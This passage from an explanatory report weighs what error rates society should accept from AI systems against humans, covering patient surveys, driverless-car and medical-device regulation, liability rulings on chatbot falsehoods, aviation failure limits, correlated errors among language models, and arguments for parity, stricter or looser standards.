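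The average score for a human first reader was tiny, probably because some people wanted a human and others wanted AI, so their preferences cancelled out. When Clinton and colleagues calculated each feature's share of importance, the choice between a human and an AI first reader still accounted for 10.9 percent, compared with 34.4 percent for the error rate. In written comments, a consistent minority said that people should make decisions about people, and perhaps the most common comment was that AI should assist while a human makes the final decision.

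The participants had volunteered, and more than half of the 374 who started the survey didn't finish it. The results also depend on the options offered. Error rates would probably have mattered much less if they had ranged only from 5 to 6 percent. But when the options had the same error rate and the same check, these patients as a group had no clear preference for a human reader, which challenges the idea that patients always hold AI to a stricter standard.

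### What people do with a chatbot's errors

An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar suggests that many people who demand near-perfect AI in a survey don't check what a chatbot tells them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it a question from a prepared list and got false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

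Some participants also saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong, while others got a button for checking the answer. The icon alone did not reduce trust. When checking a health claim was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked the button to do it, and trust fell only among those who clicked. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the button may not have caused all of the difference.

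Many people also use chatbots without knowing how often they are wrong. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* cites surveys in which 17 percent of Americans used general-purpose AI tools for health questions at least once a month, and the share of British family doctors using such tools rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 25 percent in 2025. In the Swedish survey, just over 70 percent of doctors had tried chat-based AI, but few used it for clinical decisions.

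People may behave this way and still be sincere in their stated demands. Someone can reasonably ask a chatbot about a rash and still want a much stricter standard for deciding who needs an ambulance. But people can only apply a standard to errors they notice. Few users would know that a fluent answer had fallen short of their own standard, so a chatbot's popularity is poor evidence that they accept its error rate.

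### Whether stated demands should set policy

Turning the Swedish answers directly into a rule could harm patients. Suppose an AI system catches 92 of every 100 chest-pain emergencies and makes fewer unnecessary referrals than the nurse. It would meet neither the doctors' limit nor the public's. If the clinic rejected the system and kept relying on the nurse, 16 of every 100 emergencies would be missed instead of 8. Respondents might have chosen a lower limit if the questionnaire had given them this comparison.

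Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND report, which estimated that introducing driverless cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That estimate assumes that people would use the cars. If most refuse, many of those lives won't be saved, so regulators can't ignore public opinion even when they think it is mistaken.

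But public opinion can change faster than the technology. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 to 73 percent between October 2017 and April 2018. Shariff and colleagues link the rise partly to widely reported fatal crashes, and warn that "public attitudes are, of course, not public policy". A regulator that followed such polls would have had to tighten its safety threshold within six months.

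*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that developers currently set most performance targets, often without any sign that they have considered what patients and doctors want. Developers also have an interest in setting targets that their products can meet.

Surveys are more useful for deciding which errors matter most than for setting a single acceptable rate. The women in Stockholm said they would rather have more unnecessary follow-up appointments than risk a missed cancer. A screening programme could use that preference when adjusting its software, as long as it also considered the burden of the extra appointments. People may also care about who is affected by the errors. Ploug (2021), reporting a Danish survey on AI in healthcare, recommends that public policy give priority to systems that developers have tested for discrimination, which an average error rate can hide.

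A better survey would ask people to choose between options that a hospital could provide. It could describe a nurse who misses 16 of 100 emergencies, an AI system that misses 8, and the two working together, with the waiting time and number of unnecessary referrals for each. It could also tell only half of the respondents which options use AI. Any difference between the two halves' choices would show how much people cared about AI itself, apart from its errors.

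## Standards set by laws and regulators

Survey respondents can ask for an AI system that never misses an emergency, but regulators have to choose a standard that a real product could meet, and then decide whether a particular product has met it. Hardly any regulators accept a machine just because it errs no more often than the average person.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. Under the Act's section *Statement of safety principles* (2024), the principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer than they would be without the vehicles.

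The phrase comes from the law on human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below it. Courts don't base that standard on what most motorists do. A driver who crashed while reading a text message could not avoid conviction by proving that half of all drivers read texts while driving.

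In June 2026 the UK government published draft principles for driverless vehicles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). It describes careful and competent driving as a higher standard than average driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving. Under the draft, driverless vehicles would have to match careful and competent drivers, although the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would allow a stricter rule. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable standard above this one, and that demanding more would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

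The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce reliable crash rates, some police forces' collision records have been faulty, and crash data are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

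Examiners can assess how a vehicle drives before it goes on sale, but they are unlikely to see a fault that appears once in a million miles. The government expects vehicles that drive well to be safer overall, and will need its planned annual reports to check this. The draft says that any comparison with human drivers should use drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. No crash rate exists for such drivers, although Waymo simulates an attentive driver.

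The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In 2025 the government planned to have the Act's detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027 (UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*).

### Reducing harm overall

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission of lawyers, engineers, philosophers and others to advise on automated driving. In *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the commission concluded that licensing the technology is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks and accepted that some unavoidable accidents would remain. It did not specify how large the reduction in harm must be.

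The same car can pass the German test and fail the British one. Suppose people drive 90 percent of their miles carefully, with 1 crash per million miles, and 10 percent carelessly, with 11 crashes per million miles. Their average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 crashes per million miles. A driverless car with 1.5 would cut crashes by a quarter if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, which would satisfy the German commission. But it would crash 50 percent more often than careful drivers, so it would fail the British standard. It would also make the roads more dangerous if almost all its customers already drove carefully.

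Reducing total harm can also leave some people worse off. A fleet that saved 100 car occupants but killed 20 more cyclists would still reduce total deaths. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

### A human driver in numbers

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. Regulators can decide which crashes such a system must avoid by simulating what a competent and careful human driver would have done.

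The first of the regulation's two models simulates a driver's response when a car in the next lane starts to cut in. Once that car's centre has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 130 kilometres per hour, the driver's car travels about 42 metres before braking begins. Reaching nearly full braking takes another 0.6 seconds. A crash counts as preventable if this driver would have avoided it, and the automated system has to avoid it too. The second model's driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the danger. Under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that a human could not.

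Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a study that filmed American volunteers as they drove. In each, another car cut in sharply and the volunteer braked in time. The first model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three cases. The second usually braked much earlier than they did.

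The sample favours the volunteers, because it includes only events in which they avoided a crash. Even so, a model meant to represent a careful driver should not crash where ordinary people stopped. The error also affects the approval decision, because if the simulated driver brakes later, more crashes count as unpreventable and a manufacturer can excuse more failures.

Newer UN rules leave the calculation to manufacturers. In June 2026 a UN forum approved regulations requiring fully driverless vehicles to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). The draft relied on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and set no single performance figure (Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). Under proposed guidance, the careful driver is a "general concept", and manufacturers should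 explain how they apply it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). Two companies could therefore satisfy the same rule using different models of a careful driver. The version for countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations treaty notice (2026)).

### Medical devices

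Medical regulators often compare a new device with an older one. Most devices that need clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) get it through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer names a similar device already legally on sale (the predicate) and shows that the new one has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. It doesn't have to compare the device with doctors' error rates. A new device can therefore pass by matching a mediocre predicate, and small losses can add up over several products, as they can with non-inferiority margins.

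In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, through a route for devices with no predicate (a similar device already on the market). Its makers had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre provided the reference diagnoses, using more detailed images. The trial had no comparison group of doctors, so the makers set minimum targets in advance, 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. The system scored 87.2 and 90.7 percent. The sensitivity target was well above the 33 to 73 percent that ophthalmologists had achieved when examining patients' eyes in earlier studies cited in the trial report.

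For software that helps doctors by marking suspicious areas on scans, FDA guidance describes studies that compare how well doctors read the same images with and without it. A program can pass such a study even if it performs worse than doctors on its own, provided they do better with its help. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum similarly advised developers in January 2025 to assess the person and the AI as a team. In draft guidance the same month, the FDA asked manufacturers to check performance in different patient groups and plan how to monitor it after release.

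Some medical software is exempt from these tests. Certain programs that advise doctors are not considered devices under US law if the doctors can review the reasons for each recommendation themselves. The FDA revised its guidance on such programs in January 2026. The exemption relies on doctors checking the advice, and the New York study of AI-written hospital summaries gives some reason to doubt that they will.

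European law requires a medical device's benefits to outweigh its risks, given the current state of the art. Manufacturers can sometimes use clinical data from an equivalent device, but they still have to justify the balance of benefits and risks for their own device. The state of the art may include how well doctors perform the same task unaided, so a human baseline can be part of the evidence without being the acceptance threshold.

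### What the EU AI Act says about accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must include the system's level of accuracy and how the developer measured it. Developers must also make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

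The article does not specify what level is appropriate, which measure to use or whether to compare the system with people. Under another part of the Act, compliance should take account of a system's purpose and the state of the art. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. Its developer could call that appropriate because human recruiters reject 15 percent, while a regulator could object that a rival product rejects 5 percent. The Act calls for the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and technical standards are supposed to supply more detail.

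These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it factual questions, so the article sets no limit on how often such a chatbot may be wrong. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, mostly concern documentation, copyright and serious risks.

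### The reasonable person and the reasonable machine

Courts also set standards after something has gone wrong. In negligence law, a person who causes harm is liable if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. The reasonable person is an ideal. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, although no learner could be expected to meet it.

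Courts can require a precaution even when it is not common practice. In 1928 two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand found the tugs unseaworthy without them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

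In many countries, product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective machine, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott objected that this could discourage automation that would reduce accidents. He proposed that if a manufacturer can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should apply negligence instead and judge what the machine did. He also argued that once such machines are common, courts should judge people by what a reasonable computer would have done. A radiologist could then be negligent for missing a tumour that most colleagues would have missed but ordinary software would have found.

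In 2023, William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, the driverless-car researcher, proposed instead to hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible when the computer falls short. A good overall record would not be a defence. If a fleet caused 20 crashes where people would have caused 100, but a careful person would have avoided 5 of those 20, the victims of those 5 could still claim compensation.

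Widen and Koopman have the better rule for compensation, because the law already treats people this way: a driver with 30 years of safe driving still has to pay for one careless turn. Abbott's concern about discouraging safer machines is reasonable, but a fleet that causes a fifth as many crashes should also have far fewer claims to pay. His proposal is more persuasive as a warning to professionals who refuse to use a better tool.

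The EU has kept strict product liability and explicitly extended it to software. Under a revised directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. This test includes no human baseline or statistical threshold.

### False statements by chatbots

Recent rulings on false statements have also paid little attention to how often people make them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

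The radio host Mark Walters lost a defamation case against OpenAI in the US state of Georgia in 2025. ChatGPT had given a journalist a false statement that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Holding the company at fault just because its model could make mistakes would have made it liable without negligence.

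In May 2026, a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews as the company's own content and held it directly liable for false factual claims in them (LG München I, 2026). The overviews had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams and operating under changing names, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the overviews used their own wording and made claims that appeared in no source, and that treating them as search results would have left victims without a remedy. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation if it repeats the claims.

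The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026)). It is not a finding of negligence, since German courts can order someone to stop making a false statement without proof of fault. Google's error rate is irrelevant to such an order, just as a newspaper that falsely accused the publisher of fraud could not defend itself by pointing to its accurate stories.

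### Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit

Aviation has one of the best-known fixed standards. American and European rules for large aircraft require any catastrophic system failure to be extremely improbable, which official guidance interprets as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also forbid designs in which a single fault could cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault is.

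Aviation regulators derived their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from the accident record. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had occurred about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft might have 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. The limit applies to each type of failure, so the total for the aircraft could be 100 times higher.

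The limit does not depend on how often pilots make mistakes, but engineers still make assumptions about pilots when they decide how serious a failure would be. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct the plane if its flight-control software pushed the nose down by mistake, so it classified that failure as less than catastrophic. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it counts on users to catch a model's errors.

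Engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion failure rate by combining the failure rates of components, because nobody can confirm it just by flying the aircraft. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰).

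This calculation depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If 1 percent of the first system's failures had a cause that also disabled the second, both would fail together about once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the limit allows. Two copies of a language model make correlated errors, so using one to check the other protects much less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

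Aviation regulators require developers to specify what software must do, trace each requirement to the code and test the software thoroughly. They don't rely on failure probabilities for software. Developers of language models can't trace an answer about contract law to a written requirement in the same way, because the model's behaviour comes from training. They also lack a complete definition of failure. Engineers can agree that losing control of an aircraft is catastrophic, but two lawyers may disagree about whether a summary is misleading.

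More use does not solve this problem. A popular chatbot could produce 3 billion answers within days, but nobody could check them all, and the next 3 billion might concern different subjects. Developers can, however, set strict limits for narrower functions around a model. For example, a hospital could let a model draft prescriptions and use conventional software to block any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers could specify and test that block without knowing how often the model, or a doctor, gets the dose wrong.

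## Arguments for parity, for a higher standard and for a lower one

A common argument in public debate is that a machine's mistakes are acceptable because people make mistakes too, though few regulators would approve a machine for that reason alone. Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, uses the argument against critics who complain that a language model gives different answers to the same question. Miessler replies that a hundred security experts would also disagree about how to assess the same target, and that a single expert asked ten times over a few months would give varying answers.

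This is a good answer to anyone who rejects AI merely for being inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the experts or the model are consistent enough for the job. A company whose experts gave conflicting advice might give them all a checklist, and it could require a model to follow one too.

### What "people err too" leaves out

Suppose a model drafts discharge letters for a hospital and gets a drug dose wrong. A manager points out that doctors get doses wrong too. To conclude that the hospital may accept such errors from the model, the manager also has to assume that:

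- a doctor would otherwise have written the letter;
- doctors make such errors at least as often in similar letters;
- the doctors' errors do at least as much harm, after pharmacists and others have caught what they can;
- the hospital is right to accept the doctors' errors;
- no affordable safeguard would prevent the error.

Axbom's comparison with a calculator is an objection to the assumption that a human would otherwise do the work. If ordinary software could copy the dose from the prescription record almost without error, the doctors' error rate is irrelevant. If nobody would have written a letter, the manager should compare an occasionally wrong letter with no letter.

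Hospitals often tolerate doctors' errors because doctors get tired and forget things, and nobody has found a way to prevent these errors. That excuse doesn't apply to a machine that doesn't get tired, though the machine may have limits of its own. If the hospital could cheaply block any dose above a safe maximum, it should do so in doctors' letters as well as the model's.

Even if all five assumptions are true, they justify using the system but don't excuse the mistake. The patient who received the wrong dose may still deserve an apology, treatment and compensation.

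### The case for parity

If an AI system does less harm than the people it would replace, refusing to use it causes preventable harm. The victims of a delay are just as real as the victims of a faulty machine, though they are harder to identify.

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated how many lives driverless cars would save if they went on sale early or late. They describe two of their 500 simulated futures. In one, Americans could buy the cars from 2020, when they were 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars became about 90 percent safer by 2035, drove 80 percent of all miles by 2060 and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators kept the cars off the market until 2040, when they were nearly perfect. Buyers then adopted them faster, but they saved only 580,000 lives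 by 2070.

Introducing automated cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 modeled futures. This result depends on assumptions the researchers chose, which makes it less conclusive. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve. Its users enter those figures, along with the growth in travel, improvements in ordinary cars and how far companies can upgrade cars they have already sold.

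The argument for parity depends mostly on how fast the technology improves. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 80 percent of the miles and stayed 10 percent safer than people, they would prevent about 3,000 deaths a year (37,000 × 0.8 × 0.1). At 90 percent safer, they would prevent about 27,000, so most of the benefit would come from improvements made after the cars are introduced. A car that only matched the average driver would prevent no deaths at first, so the case for allowing it depends entirely on later improvement.

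Kalra and Groves assumed that cars learn faster when more of them are on the road. That is plausible, but companies may not need to sell a barely better car to the whole country to get the experience. By 2026 Waymo, whose service was limited to a few cities, was reporting 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Public anger is another risk. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a robotics company, Nuro, and had worked on Google's driverless cars, but said neither the spouse nor those companies had influenced the research.

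Some people in medicine also argue for parity. Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, accepts that people have good reason to distrust AI, because its behavior in new situations is hard to predict. But radiologists also have biases and explain their decisions poorly, and we trust them partly because we assume they think as we do. Mazurowski concludes that AI and radiologists deserve similar expectations and a "healthy mistrust".

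The main objection to parity is that equal error rates don't guarantee equal harm. A defender of parity can accept this and compare the harm that remains after every check, which is what the original argument was about. But few benchmarks provide the information needed for that comparison.

### Errors that nobody catches

The number of errors that get past reviewers is

uncaught errors = cases × error rate × (1 − share caught).

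Suppose people handle 10,000 cases and err in 5 percent of them, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors. That leaves 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 200 uncaught errors. Suppose an AI system errs in 3 percent of the same cases, but reviewers catch only 20 percent of its errors. That leaves 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.8 = 240. The AI makes 200 fewer errors than the people, but 40 more go uncaught. For the AI to match the people, reviewers would have to catch a third of its errors, or its error rate would have to fall to 2.5 percent if they still caught only 20 percent.

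Reviewers often catch less than 60 percent of people's errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which scientists reviewing a manuscript found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in it. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which doctors did about as badly with AI drafts. Twenty doctors reviewed 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Only five to seven of the doctors (25 to 35 percent) dealt properly with each error. According to Medical Economics, all but one of the doctors sent at least one faulty reply. These figures don't show that AI errors are harder to catch than human ones, because the tasks were so different.

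There is better evidence that people can trust AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers made its first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the experiment can't show how often real software misleads radiologists.

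Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a visual search experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports the same effect in breast screening, where readers missed cancers they would have found if cancers had been common. If checking an AI system's work is similar, the larger share of missed errors will offset some of the benefit of a lower error rate.

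People may also deliberately check a better system less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time needed to repair a missed error. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to fix, but 600 minutes to put right once it has escaped, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. Above that rate, the worker checks just enough to bring it down to 0.85 percent, whether the AI errs 2 percent of the time or 10 percent, so a better model saves time without reducing the errors that escape.

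That is a prediction about an ideally rational worker, and Lijo tested parts of the model only on an AI reviewer. When Lijo told the reviewer that a drafting system made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through.

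Schneier and Sanders think existing checks miss AI errors because the errors are strange and, unlike human errors, don't cluster where a reviewer would look. A model might solve a calculus problem and then forget what money is while writing a business plan. Cook's *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* describes nearly the opposite problem, that AI errors tend to be plausible because a model produces likely words. It might name Chicago as the capital of Illinois, but it wouldn't name Seattle. The two kinds of error need different checks, because a reviewer will spot an absurd claim by reading the right page but can find a plausible error only by looking up the fact.

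Schneier and Sanders suggest either training models to make more human-like mistakes or inventing checks for the mistakes people wouldn't make, such as the repeated questioning that helped with Apple's small model. If such checks work more widely, the case for a higher standard weakens, but a buyer should measure how many mistakes they catch before relying on them.

### Errors that models share

If one model replaces 1,000 clerks and errs as often as they did, the total number of errors stays the same. The danger is that the model may fail on every similar case at once, and that a second model brought in to check it may fail on the same cases.

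*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

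Random choice is too low a baseline for shared failure, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people probably choose the same ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by estimating how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure still averaged 0.17 among the most similar pairs of models and 0.09 among the least similar. This adjustment may go too far, since it also removes mistakes that nearly every model makes.

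The effect is large among recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. The models were 91 to 93 percent accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

Suppose two such models each err 8 percent of the time and one checks the other. In 10,000 cases, the first makes 800 errors. If the errors were independent, the second would also make 64 of them (10,000 × 0.08²), and the check would catch 92 percent. At 7.7 times that rate, the second also makes about 490 of them, and the check catches about 39 percent.

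Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. With *n* judges and an average error correlation of *ρ*, the number is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The three models had an average correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate judges appear to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't show whether three human judges would have done better.

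*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) offers only a weak comparison with humans. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast, which tends to raise the correlation because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures come from earlier research, so the gap may partly reflect different questions or methods.

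Whether using several models helps depends on the task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Pooling helps more in a search because an error caught by one system counts even if the others miss it. Pooling probably also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

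Shared errors can also exclude the same person everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and human recruiters would also agree about many of them. The simulation shows how agreement can exclude people, but it doesn't show that AI excludes more people than recruiters do.

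### Imposed risk and responsibility

Pedestrians have no say in whether a robotaxi drives near them, unlike the passengers who choose to ride in it. Many people think a risk needs a stronger justification when someone else imposes it, particularly on people who get little in return. But pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and if a robotaxi is less likely than a human driver to hit them, it reduces the risk that others impose on them.

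That objection holds if the robotaxi is safer for each group of road users, but not if it protects its passengers at the expense of cyclists. Concern about imposed risk is therefore a good reason to require separate results for the people who bear the risk, but a weaker reason to demand a large improvement on the average.

Responsibility is a different problem, because a model cannot lose a licence for a careless mistake as a doctor can. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that society must hold powerful systems accountable when they replace or assist human decisions, and judge them by "at least" the standard that applies to a person in the same situation. Its examples include a nurse diagnosing sepsis and a judge passing sentence.

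Someone can usually be held responsible for a machine's errors, as Air Canada was when its chatbot misinformed a passenger. A hospital can accept liability in advance, keep records of what the software recommended and give patients a person to complain to. These arrangements make the lack of a human decision-maker a much weaker reason to demand fewer errors from the software. A lower error rate is not enough without them, because injured patients may get no compensation and the software company has less reason to fix the fault.

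### The case for a less accurate system

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, argue that hospitals can sometimes be right to use AI that is less accurate than people. They compare the AI with the "best, reasonably available human" who could have made the decision. This excludes a world expert who can't see every patient, and a careless doctor when a better one is available. In practice, that person is often whoever the AI would replace.

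One of their reasons is speed. They describe software called Sepsis Watch that can predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a median of five hours before clinical signs appear. Each hour of delay in treatment raises the risk of death by roughly 8 percent. In their invented example, doctors assess 100 patients with 90 percent accuracy, but 15 patients die, 5 because the doctors missed their sepsis and 10 because the diagnosis came too late. The AI is 80 percent accurate, with 10 missed cases and 10 false alarms, but it diagnoses every other case in time. Even if all 10 missed patients die, five fewer patients die than with the doctors.

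The example's wording obscures how much depends on the type of error. Mainz and colleagues also write that all 100 patients develop sepsis and that the AI detects only 80 of them. If the 20 it missed all died, the AI would do worse than the doctors. On the example's assumptions, the AI does better only if it misses fewer than 15 cases.

Mainz and colleagues limit the argument to situations where delay is very dangerous and unnecessary treatment does little harm. Antibiotics and fluids are fairly safe for an individual patient, although overuse of antibiotics can make bacteria resistant. The same reasoning wouldn't justify a fast, inaccurate test that led to major surgery on healthy people.

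Their other reason is that if AI is cheaper, a hospital can spend the savings on other patients. They cite a study estimating that using AI in Singapore's diabetic screening would save about $15 million a year by 2050. But the estimate included no loss of accuracy, so it doesn't show that hospitals have to accept more errors to save money.

Moving money between patients also raises a question of fairness. Mainz and colleagues give the example of a hospital that replaces its doctors with a cheaper, slightly less accurate system for diagnosing gastric cancer, and spends the savings on better treatment for broken ankles. Far more people break an ankle than get gastric cancer, so the total benefit could be larger, but a few people would die so that many others could recover slightly better.

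A strict utilitarian would approve if total welfare rose. Many other philosophers would not, because they think no number of small benefits can outweigh a death. Mainz and colleagues leave this dispute open, but reply that their argument still applies when a hospital accepts less accuracy for a mild disease to treat a more serious one. They also allow for a minimum accuracy that a hospital owes every patient.

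Suppose a cheaper system misses 20 more cancers a year, and the savings pay for screening that finds 50 equally dangerous cancers in people who now get none. The hospital finds 30 more cancers overall. The 20 patients still have a complaint, but so would the 50 if the hospital kept paying for the more accurate system. This argument for the cheaper system fails if the hospital's owners keep the savings as profit.

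Outside medicine, Lijo's break-even cost expresses a similar trade-off as the time saved per task divided by the extra errors that escape per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to put right. In the example with 240 uncaught AI errors and 200 human ones, the AI lets through 0.004 more errors per case. If it saves six minutes per case, the break-even cost is 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. That may be acceptable for misfiled invoices, but saved time cannot compensate someone for a wrongful arrest.

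### When each standard gives the right answer

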